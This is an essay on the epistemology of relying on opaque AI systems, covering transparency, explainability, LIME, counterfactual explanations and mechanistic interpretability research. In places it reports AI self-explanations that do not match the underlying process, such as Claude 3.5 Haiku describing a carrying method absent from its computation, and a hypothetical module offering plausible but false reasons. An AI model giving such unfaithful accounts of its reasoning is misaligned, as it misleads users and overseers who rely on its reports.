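# Transparency, explainability and justified reliance on AI systems

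## What it is to rely on a system, and what the main terms mean

Hospitals, banks, courts and laboratories use artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose workings nobody fully understands. Whether people are justified in relying on these systems is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the grounds for belief. Three ideas recur in the debate and are easy to confuse: transparency, explainability and justified reliance. A system is transparent to a given person if that person can inspect its workings. It is explainable if an account is available that lets someone understand why it produced an output or behaves as it does. Reliance on a system is justified if there are adequate grounds for it, whether or not the output turns out to be right.

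Suppose a diagnostic system recommends treating a patient for a heart condition that the doctor would not have suspected. The system learned from decades of patient records, and on past cases it made fewer errors than experienced physicians. It gives no reasons for its recommendation, and its developers cannot supply any. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes similar cases, in which neural networks successfully diagnose or predict disease but their developers often cannot give reasons for the networks' decisions. Doctors tend not to use such tools, even ones that reduce error. Yet Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that if AI surpasses clinicians at key tasks, doctors will have an epistemic obligation to defer to it or to align their own judgements with it.

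This case raises three questions. The first is whether transparency gives explainability, that is, whether anyone could explain the recommendation if the hospital obtained the system's code and every number inside it. The second is whether explainability needs transparency, or whether someone could explain the recommendation without looking inside the system. The third is whether justified reliance needs either, or whether the system's record of accuracy is enough to justify the doctor in following the recommendation.

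### Relying on a thing and trusting a person

An AI system is, at least for most purposes, an artifact, a thing that people make for a purpose and rely on without treating it as a person. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) takes its account of reliance from the philosopher Richard Holton, for whom relying on something means acting on the supposition that it will do its job. This does not require believing that it will, since a climber may rely on a doubtful rope because there is no better one. People who rely on an AI system suppose that its output is good enough for their purpose, and they form beliefs as well as act on that supposition. A doctor who prescribes the treatment a system recommends is relying on the system, even if she privately doubts it. Empirical researchers use the word in much the same way. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in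 AI* (2023) treats reliance as behaviour, such as a physician accepting a system's predictions, and allows that it can occur with little or no trust.

Most philosophers think that trust involves reliance and something more. In the standard example, which Annette Baier gave in 1986, Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If Kant had overslept one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. In Hatherley's example, a burglar has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and plans a break-in around that routine. The burglar relies on the homeowner, but it would be odd to call this trust.

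Accounts differ on what trust adds to reliance. For Baier, it is reliance on the other person's good will. For Russell Hardin, it is the belief that the other person takes our interests into account because they are ours. Other philosophers say that we rely on people when we predict what they will do, and trust them when we judge that they ought to do it. Hatherley argues that medical AI fits none of these accounts, because a diagnostic system has no good will or other motives and cannot bear an obligation. If it misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, blaming the system seems misguided, and people instead hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) similarly notes that it is hard to say what feeling betrayed by a car would amount to.

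Some writers disagree. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, argues that people really do trust inanimate objects, for instance to hold their weight. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp hold that artifacts have functions, that functions come with norms, and that an artifact can be trustworthy by meeting the obligations these norms create. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations in the sense that trust requires. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) keeps the word "trust" for a different reason, because people ascribe intentions to AI models even though the models are tools. The fact that people do this does not make the ascription correct. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also uses "trust" broadly, as everyday speech does, while granting that calling AI trustworthy risks anthropomorphising it.

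This argument makes fairly little difference to the doctor. If trust is reliance plus something else, then anyone who trusts a system also relies on it, so the question of what justifies that reliance arises on every view. Trust in the richer sense still has a place in the hospital, but it applies most naturally to people and institutions. *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) concludes that we should aim to make the whole socio-technical context around AI worthy of trust, rather than just the system itself.

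### Whether the believer must have access to the grounds

Epistemologists call a belief justified when it has the right kind of support. A justified belief can still be false, as when a doctor with excellent grounds makes the wrong diagnosis, and a guess can be true without being justified. Epistemologists have long disagreed about whether the believer must be able to access the support.

Internalists most commonly hold that what justifies a belief is accessible to the believer through reflection or introspection, so two people with exactly the same inner perspective are justified in believing the same things. Externalists deny that justification depends wholly on such factors. Many of them think it matters whether the belief came from a process that usually yields true beliefs, which can be so even when the believer has no way of telling.

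The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, by Clayton Littlejohn (2025), describes cases used to support each view. Laurence BonJour's case supports internalism. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the US president is in New York. BonJour expects us to agree that this belief is unjustified, despite the reliable process behind it. Amia Srinivasan's case supports externalism. Nour, a British woman of Arab descent, leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist against Arabs, though she cannot point to anything he did that shows it. She is right, and her belief comes from subtle cues she registered unconsciously. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows this and that her belief is justified. Many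 externalists think justification requires reliability but also depends on something about the believer's own perspective.

Unlike Norman, a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system has seen the test results. This difference matters, even though the two cases can look alike, because the doctor can reflect on the results and cite them. An internalist can therefore accept the doctor's knowledge of them as a ground.

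This is easy to miss because philosophers of computing also use "internalist" and "externalist" for a different contrast. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) sorts theories by whether justification comes from inside or outside the *algorithm*. Internalist theories hold that a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to think that this was the path. Durán's own view, computational reliabilism, is externalist and holds that the person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated the output. A test record is external in Durán's sense because it lies outside the algorithm, but the doctor's knowledge of it is internal in BonJour's sense because the doctor has access to it. Requiring that grounds be accessible to the believer is therefore not yet a reason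 to examine the algorithm's inner workings.

### Opacity and its sources

Most later work on opacity builds on a definition that Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, when writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know some "epistemically relevant" element of it at that time. It is *essentially* opaque to the person if, because of the kind of being they are, they could not know all of its epistemically relevant elements.

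*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) stresses that opacity, on this definition, is relative to a person. What is impossible to know also depends on practical limits of time, money and computing power. Different people need to know different things. A developer may want the parameters a network has learned, but for many other people these are the wrong elements to look at.

Later writers have adjusted Humphreys's definition. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek tie opacity to justification, so that a process is opaque to people who cannot access and survey all the steps of the justification. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, welcomes this change, arguing that people who ask why a system rejected their credit application want reasons and not only causes. Claus Beisbart defines opacity by how hard something is to know rather than by what anyone happens to know. A ten-line program that a competent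 scientist has never read is opaque to that scientist by Humphreys's definition, but hardly opaque at all by Beisbart's. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, largely side with Beisbart, partly because Humphreys leaves it unclear what makes an element relevant. Humphreys's definition has the advantage of taking the particular person into account, and it works well enough if "relevant" means relevant to that person's question.

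Different obstacles can keep people from knowing how a system works. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification, which lists secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and scale and complexity. COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, is an example of secrecy. It is proprietary, and its documentation indicates that complexity is not the obstacle. A patient who receives the full source code of a diagnostic program may lack the expertise to read it. Scale and complexity prevent even specialists from understanding some systems, such as a deep neural network whose internal state consists of millions of interdependent values.

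These sources of opacity call for different remedies. A court can order disclosure, and a patient can hire an expert, but neither step removes the opacity that comes from scale. Müller similarly distinguishes "shallow" opacity, where a bank could find out why its system rejected an application but does not tell the applicant, from standard black-box opacity, where the bank's analysts do not know either. In a third kind, "deep" opacity, the analysts could not possibly know. The doctor faces at least the standard kind.

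### What "transparency" means

Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise, and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that skilled users and builders may lack when a system is opaque to them.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules the system uses to turn inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it, because programmers who join sub-models of oceans, ice and clouds add local fixes that work for no principled reason. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists lacked some of it for two standard software packages, and found coding errors only when they implemented the same model in both and compared the results. Run transparency is knowledge of a particular run, including the hardware and input data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, which nobody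 could discover by reading the program.

Creel argues that a system can have any one of these without the others. The diagnostic network's developers, for example, may know what arithmetic each unit performs and which patient's data went in without knowing what rule the network has learned for recognising heart disease.

Creel's three forms of transparency are all forms of knowledge, so they require more than openness, since someone can open a file and learn nothing from it. Definitions in the literature differ on whether access is enough. On an access-based definition, a system is transparent to people who can inspect its internal workings. Durán describes transparency along these lines, as uncovering functions, variables and other internal properties and linking them to outputs. On an audience-based definition, transparency depends on what some audience can understand and use. In the fullest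 version, from Hayes and colleagues, there is transparency about some X when relevant and understandable information about X is available and accessible to an audience A, and the information is sufficient for A for a purpose P.

In the hospital example, publishing every parameter of the diagnostic network would make it transparent to the doctor on the access-based definition. It would not make the network any more transparent on the audience-based definition, because the doctor cannot use the numbers to assess the recommendation. A two-page summary of the training data, error rates and known weaknesses might make the system transparent to the doctor for the purpose of deciding whether to use it, without revealing how it works internally.

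Some disputes about transparency depend only on whether the word means access or includes understanding. The claim that transparency brings understanding is true by definition if the word includes understanding, but may well be false if it means only access. *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* (2022) identifies a related ambiguity, between transparency as a property of AI systems and transparency as the epistemic situation of the people who deal with them. Some philosophers of technology use the word in nearly the opposite way. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, contrast seeing *into* a device with seeing *through* it, as practised users do when they attend to the task and stop noticing the tool. They also point out that the European Commission's expert group on AI made transparency one of its seven key requirements in 2019 without defining it further.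 The access-based sense is the more useful default because it leaves open whether inspection leads to understanding.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One way to get an explanation of an output is to use an interpretable model, which people can follow directly. The usual example is a short decision tree. Its first branch might depend on whether the patient is over sixty, and the next on whether blood pressure exceeds some threshold, so the doctor can trace the route to the recommendation by hand. Zachary Lipton suggests that a model is simple in this sense if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Creel objects that someone can follow one route without understanding the model as a whole. A large program may have a few easy paths, such as the one that leads straight to an error message,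 and be incomprehensible everywhere else.

The other way is to leave a complicated system as it is and explain its output afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. A well-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. To explain one patient's diagnosis, LIME queries the diagnostic system about similar cases, records the outputs, and fits a simple model, often a linear one, to the results. It does this without reading the network's parameters. The simple model's weights indicate which features counted for and against the diagnosis. For a diagnosis of flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache in favour and the absence of fatigue against. A post-hoc explanation can also come from the system itself, as when a language model writes out reasons for an answer it has just given.

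A decision tree is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe the system. LIME uses a separate linear model to approximate the system's behaviour near a single case, and the approximation may be good or poor. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the system actually does. A doctor who reads "sneezing, headache" in a LIME explanation learns which symptoms carry weight in the linear model, but cannot tell from the list alone whether the same symptoms carry weight in the diagnostic network.

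## Why open access to a system does not explain it

Even with the diagnostic system's full code and parameters, the doctor cannot say why it recommended treatment for a heart condition and not for a lung infection. AI companies are in much the same position with their own products. Anthropic has every parameter of its Claude language models, but its research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, opens with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

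The doctor has plenty of information, but an explanation has to pick out the few things that made a difference. It also has to show why one thing happened rather than another, usually the one the listener expected. Tim Miller's 2019 review of research on explanation stressed this point, and *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) takes it up, adding that an explanation has to suit what the listener already knows. Rozario and Čevora (2023) write in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* that "quantum physics" is enough to explain a famous experiment with light to one of them, but not to the other. Access provides none of this, because every reader gets the same files, whatever that reader wants to know.

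### Nine numbers and a "why" question

A very small network makes the gap visible. Exclusive-or is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Imagine that a pharmacy uses a network computing this function to check that a patient is on exactly one of two blood thinners, warfarin and apixaban. The first input is 1 if the patient takes warfarin, the second is 1 if the patient takes apixaban, and an output of 1 approves the prescription. These are all of the network's parameters:

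| Unit | First weight | Second weight | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| B | 2.2 | 2.5 | −3.6 |
| Output | 4.0 | −5.2 | −1.9 |

Each unit multiplies its two inputs by its weights, adds the constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Units A and B both read the two drug inputs, and the output unit reads A and B. For a patient on both drugs, A's total is 3.1 + 2.8 − 1.4 = 4.5, so A outputs 1. B's total is 1.1, so B also outputs 1. The output unit's total is 4.0 − 5.2 − 1.9 = −3.1, so it outputs 0, which means the prescription is rejected.

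A nurse who asks why the network rejected the prescription cannot use the table or the arithmetic, though both are complete and correct. Someone must first work out what the units do. Trying all four combinations of inputs shows that A outputs 1 when the patient takes at least one of the drugs, and B only when the patient takes both. The output unit approves when A is on and B is off. Someone must then settle what the nurse is asking, which is presumably why the network rejected this prescription when it approves most others. The answer is that the prescription contains both drugs, and the network would have approved it with either one alone. This answer also depends on what the two inputs stand for, which is not among the nine numbers.

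The network also rejects a prescription with neither drug. The parameters are the same in that case, but the explanation is nearly the opposite. Much of the precision in the table makes no difference to the outputs. Unit A's constant could be any number above −2.8 and up to zero without changing any of them, and a good explanation leaves out such details.

For a network this small, it is fair to say that the table already contained the explanation, since anyone with a pencil and some training could extract it in a few minutes. The table lacks only the meaning of the inputs. For larger networks, whether access and a little skill are still enough depends on how much work the extraction takes.

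### How size defeats a readable form

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. One example is a risk score that gives one point for each year of age above 50, half a point for each unit of systolic blood pressure above 120, ten points for smoking and fifteen for diabetes, and recommends treatment above 30 points. A 62-year-old smoker without diabetes whose blood pressure is 144 scores 12 + 12 + 10 = 34. The doctor can see at once that either not smoking or having blood pressure ten units lower would have brought the score below the treatment threshold, to 24 or 29 respectively.

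A model of the same form could use ten thousand inputs, such as every laboratory value, past prescription and word in the patient's notes. Someone doing one multiplication every five seconds would need almost fourteen hours to check a single recommendation. The total might again be 34, but it would be the sum of thousands of tiny contributions, none of which would have changed the recommendation by itself. A list of the ten largest contributions would be short enough to read but could leave out most of the score.

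Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation in reasonable time. The four-input linear model and the pharmacy's neural network are simulatable, but the ten-thousand-input linear model is not. Lipton concluded that a compact neural network can be easier to follow than a very large linear model. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) similarly follows the machine-learning writer Christoph Molnar in holding that some systems are understandable without a separate explanation because they have low complexity.

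Real systems far exceed this limit. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) described it as not unusual for a learning algorithm to extract a million features and give each its own weight, and today's language models have billions of parameters that interact in non-linear ways. Rozario and Čevora conclude that turning a neural network's prediction into something a person can grasp always means simplifying it, which makes it less accurate. This holds for a full account of the calculation, but less clearly for the answer to a narrow question, since "it rejected the prescription because both drugs were on it" is both short and fully accurate.

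### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Better tools for analysing the data might be enough to explain a system. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience tools on a microprocessor, which engineers already understand completely. They wanted to know whether these tools could be trusted on brains, where nobody can check the answer.

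The device was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. An early Atari games console used a virtually identical chip. A group called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the recordings as if they came from an animal.

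The researchers began with lesions, disabling one transistor at a time to see which games would still load. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors, however, stopped only one game. These transistors help to carry out simple operations such as addition, which one game happened to need at that point and the others did not. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong.

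Other methods misled in other ways. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, a method that checks whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another, correctly showed that the registers (small stores of data) influence the accumulator, where results collect. For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction. Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, which was a true finding but revealed little about how the chip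 processes information.

Electrical engineering students learn a satisfactory explanation of how a processor works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out. Those circuits are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy. In Creel's terms, they did not produce functional transparency, even though they started from complete run transparency.

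The study leaves open whether another method could have succeeded. Jonas and Kording point out that the lesions might have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation, and that they used the classic tools that graduate students learn. The chip does have an explanation, since its designers could give one. I think the problem is somewhat worse for AI, because no designer chose a neural network's parameters, so nobody already has an explanation to give.

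### When the explainer understands and the listener does not

Someone who fully understands a system still has to explain it to somebody else. Truong and colleagues model this process mathematically, representing what each person knows as a network of linked concepts. The explainer's network contains N concepts. The listener shares K of them, but not the one that needs explaining. At each step the explainer tries one concept. If the listener knows it, the explainer can connect it to the new concept, and the explanation succeeds.

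The assumptions are deliberately favourable to explanation. Every concept in the explainer's network links directly to every other, so an explanation can start from any shared concept. Both people are honest and want the same outcome, and nothing is lost in communication. The explainer can put all of their knowledge into words, and the listener accepts any valid chain of links. Both know N, but not how many concepts they share or which ones. Success brings a one-off benefit B, and each attempt has a cost.

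On these assumptions, the average number of attempts before success is N / (K + 1). An explainer with 300 concepts who shares two of them with the listener needs 100 attempts on average. With nine shared concepts the average falls to 30, and with 29 it falls to 10. Truong and colleagues describe a threshold of shared knowledge, but under this formula the average falls smoothly as shared concepts are added, and fastest when there are few of them.

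An explanation can fail because it is sometimes rational to stop trying. Each failed attempt suggests that the two people share less than they had hoped, which lowers the expected benefit of trying again. Let B be the benefit of a successful explanation. If every amount of overlap seemed equally likely at the start, the expected benefit is half of B on the first attempt, about a third of B after one failure and about a quarter after two. Suppose each attempt takes effort worth slightly more than a quarter of B. Both people should then give up after two failures, even if the third attempt would have worked. Explainers who are confident about the amount of overlap persist longer, because a failure changes their estimate less.

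Truong and colleagues illustrate the problem with an engineer explaining a diagnostic system to a doctor. The system is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Second opinions would be an ideal starting point because the doctor already understands them, but the engineer begins with the mathematics of training, and the consultation ends before the two find common ground.

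The model supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title. It contains no data about real conversations, and its explainer cannot ask what the listener knows, which is how good teachers shorten the search. It also predicts that explanations succeed quickly when people share a lot, after about three attempts on average with 100 shared concepts out of 300. The claim that people will permanently have to trust AI needs more support than this. The model does show that a person can have full access to a system, understand it and want to explain it, and still fail to do so in the time available.

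### Turning access into explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how neural networks work, which the neuroscience methods failed to do for the chip. Its researchers start with full access to a network and try to work out which parts do what. Individual neurons, units that each produce a single number, were an obvious place to look, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned to features, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6". *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines a circuit as a set of components and interactions that supports a specific computation.

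Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied these ideas to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and added correction terms wherever the substitute's activity differed from the original's. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which the points are features and the arrows show how strongly each feature influenced others and the output. They removed the arrows that mattered little, labelled features by looking at texts that activated them, and grouped similar features by hand. The graph describes the substitute, so it yields only hypotheses about the original model. To test these, the researchers suppressed or swapped features in the original and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

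Their best-known example is the sum 36 + 59, which the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, examined first. The model computes the answer along two parallel routes. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to one for "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

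Unlike the list of parameters, this account explains why the model gave 95 and not 92 or 94, and it leaves out millions of features that played no important part. It also applies beyond this sum. The same last-digit feature was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, apparently because it was adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. However, when asked how it had done the original sum, the model described the method that children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which did not appear in the graph.

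Lindsey and colleagues estimate informally that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, not just the arithmetic ones. Even in the successful cases, they write, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The raw graphs were of little use to them until they built an interactive tool for exploring them, and a trained researcher typically needed an hour or two to see the overall picture. So even the output of a method designed to explain needed further selection before people could understand it. Other laboratories have since reproduced and extended the technique, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe.

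Research in 2026 has made much of this work faster. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automated the grouping and labelling of features, previously done by hand, and recovered interpretable circuits on tasks that researchers had already analysed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training. Because training rewarded accurate reconstruction and did not directly reward faithful descriptions, the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

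Some researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata, at the company Goodfire, estimates in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, in an older model and with weaker tools. Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested written descriptions of neurons in a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). From a description alone, a second model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activity simulated from its description, they recovered 73%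 of the performance that could be restored. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These are large advances, and they weaken any claim that neural networks are unreadable by nature. But a reliable description of every neuron would only list the parts. The engineers' account of the microprocessor also covers how the parts work together, and Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Two leading teams have also moved away from reverse-engineering whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced this change at Google DeepMind in December 2025, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar one at Anthropic a year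 later. Lindsey attributes the change to the urgency of present-day safety work, so it is not evidence that full explanation is impossible, but complete access has not yet produced a full explanation of any leading model.

### Where the claim depends on the definition

So far, "transparency" has meant access, as it does in *Path To Gain Functional Transparency In Artificial Intelligence With Meaningful Explainability* (2023). Rozario and Čevora, following the Royal Society, would count a system as perfectly transparent if its makers shared all its source code and training data. By these definitions, transparency is clearly not sufficient for explainability.

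Under other definitions, transparency does guarantee explainability, but only because of how the word is defined. *Contextual Trust* (2023) treats transparency as the extent to which people can understand an opaque system through explanation, so a system that nobody can explain is not transparent. Transparency also guarantees explainability if it means low complexity. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* notes that the word comes to mean interpretability when people consider only the properties of the algorithm, and a skilled person can follow an interpretable model unaided.

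The definition of explainability also matters. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* calls a system explainable if it automatically produces something in the form of an explanation along with its output. The pharmacy's network produces only a 0 or a 1, so it would not be explainable however well the staff understood it. On this definition the insufficiency claim is true but trivial, because giving people access to a system does not add an output that its developers did not build.

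Under the audience-based definition from Hayes and colleagues, whether transparency includes an explanation depends on the audience's purpose. It does if the audience wants to learn why the system rejected a prescription, but it need not if the audience only wants to decide whether to use the system. A system can therefore be transparent without being explainable even when the definition of transparency requires understanding, since people may understand one thing about a system and not another.

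European policy documents have used "transparency" in the more demanding sense. According to *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI include under transparency a requirement that people can understand a system's decisions. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) found the draft AI Act less clear. The draft required enough transparency for users to "interpret the system's output". Some readers took this as a duty to explain, but others could read it more narrowly.

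## Whether an explanation needs access to the workings

A nurse could work out why the pharmacy's network rejected a prescription by trying all four combinations of drugs, without seeing any of the network's nine parameters. So at least some correct explanations require no access to a system's workings. But a diagnostic system with hundreds of inputs has too many combinations for anyone to try. An outsider has to generalise from a sample of its behaviour or accept an account that the system produces. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such generalisations and accounts count as explanations.

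### Explanation as communication

*Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) starts from how people explain themselves. A surgeon who explains why she postponed an operation reveals nothing about her neurons, and her colleagues do not expect her to. Esposito, a sociologist, follows Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, in which thoughts never pass from one person to another and listeners construct their own understanding from what a speaker offers. On this view, an explanation is a reformulation that adds whatever the particular listener needs to make sense of what happened, and it succeeds if the listener understands enough to "respond, object, elaborate".

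Esposito applies the same standard to machines. She defines transparency as passive, meaning that a system is open to inspection, and explainability as active, meaning that a system has procedures for answering its users' questions. The process that generates the answers can differ from the one that generated the output, much as people often act first and explain later. She thinks it is a double standard to demand the actual process from algorithms while accepting reasons from people. Her view also removes the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because explaining an output afterwards does not require a simpler system.

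A satisfying explanation may be false. Suppose the diagnostic system comes with a text module, which attributes the recommendation of heart treatment to a slightly abnormal electrocardiogram (ECG). The doctor can object that the abnormality is common at the patient's age, and ask about the blood tests. The explanation has then succeeded by Esposito's standard. But the network's recommendation may have depended on which ward ordered the ECG and not on its result, and the conversation would have been just as satisfying. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it added 36 and 59 included carrying the 1, a step that Lindsey and colleagues did not find in their graph of the computation. Esposito concedes that a successful explanation does not guarantee that people will use a system's results well, but this doctor has a false belief about why the system made its recommendation even before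 she uses it.

People's explanations can be false too, but their colleagues can check them. If the surgeon postponed the operation because of a fever, she should be willing to operate once the fever has gone. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, requires explanations of automated decisions to pass the same kind of check. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that we can predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as an agent that wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli argues that an explanation in these everyday terms is often enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified, even if it is incomplete and does not resemble the computation. But it must track the system's behaviour, so the ECG explanation fails if changing the ECG doesn't change the recommendation.

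Esposito's argument establishes that the person receiving an explanation doesn't need access to the system's workings, and that the explanation need not describe them. But someone still has to compare the explanation with what the system does to find out whether it is true of the system.

### Fitting a simple model near one case

LIME, which fits a simple model to a system's outputs on similar cases, takes all its evidence from behaviour. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case x as the simple model g that minimises

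L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the system. L is the local error, which measures how badly g matches f on cases around x, and π gives nearer cases more weight. Ω is the complexity of g, such as the number of features it uses. Minimising the error alone could produce a model too complicated to read, and minimising complexity alone would produce one that ignores the system.

LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a document or greying out patches of an image. It runs each copy through the system and records the output. Each copy gets a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. LIME then selects a limited number of features and fits a linear model to the weighted results. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three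 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies.

An example with a single input shows how good the fit can be. Suppose a system scores a patient's risk of a dangerous heart rhythm from blood potassium, which can be harmful when too high or too low. Unknown to the doctor, the score is 10 + 20(p − 4)², where p is the potassium level in millimoles per litre. To explain the score of 30 for a patient with a level of 5.0, LIME might query the system at 4.0, 4.5, 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0. With σ set to 0.5, these values get weights of about 0.02, 0.37, 1, 0.37 and 0.02. The best-fitting line is roughly 32.5 + 40(p − 5), so the doctor learns that each additional 0.1 of potassium adds about 4 points.

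| Potassium | System's score | Line's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 30 | −47.5 | 77.5 |
| 4.0 | 10 | −7.5 | 17.5 |
| 4.5 | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 5.0 | 30 | 32.5 | 2.5 |
| 5.5 | 55 | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| 6.0 | 90 | 72.5 | 17.5 |

Within half a unit of the patient's level, the line is wrong by at most about 2.5 points, but at 3.0 it is wrong by 77.5. A doctor who took the explanation as a general rule would conclude that low potassium is safe, although the system gives a patient at 3.0 the same score as a patient at 5.0. If all five queries were weighted equally, the line would be 10 points too high at the patient's own level.

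The choice of range can change the explanation. Five equally weighted queries spread evenly from 3.0 to 5.0 would produce a flat line at 20, which would suggest that potassium makes no difference. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, show that lines fitted to the same curve around the same point can slope in opposite directions, depending on the range. They compare the problem to telling a driver which way is north. Pointing is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road that starts out north may double back.

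Any claim about how faithful an explanation is should therefore state the range of cases it covers. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating LIME's fidelity on the sampled cases and showing the estimate to the user. They acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear approximation if the system's behaviour is very irregular even close to the case. The features used in the explanation can also be unsuitable. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of the patches that mattered cannot explain why, because the colour runs through all of them.

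### Finding a small change that alters the decision

Wachter and colleagues use counterfactual explanations instead of a substitute model. A counterfactual explanation gives the values of some variables that led to an output, and other values that would have led to a different output with everything else unchanged. In their example, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's annual income is £30,000, and would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. They intended these explanations partly to help people contest decisions.

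To find one, Wachter and colleagues keep the system f fixed and search for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises missing that output, and the second penalises moving far from the actual case x. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. To calculate d, they divide the change in each variable by how much that variable typically varies in the data, and add up the results. This measure tends to favour changing only a few variables, which keeps the explanation short.

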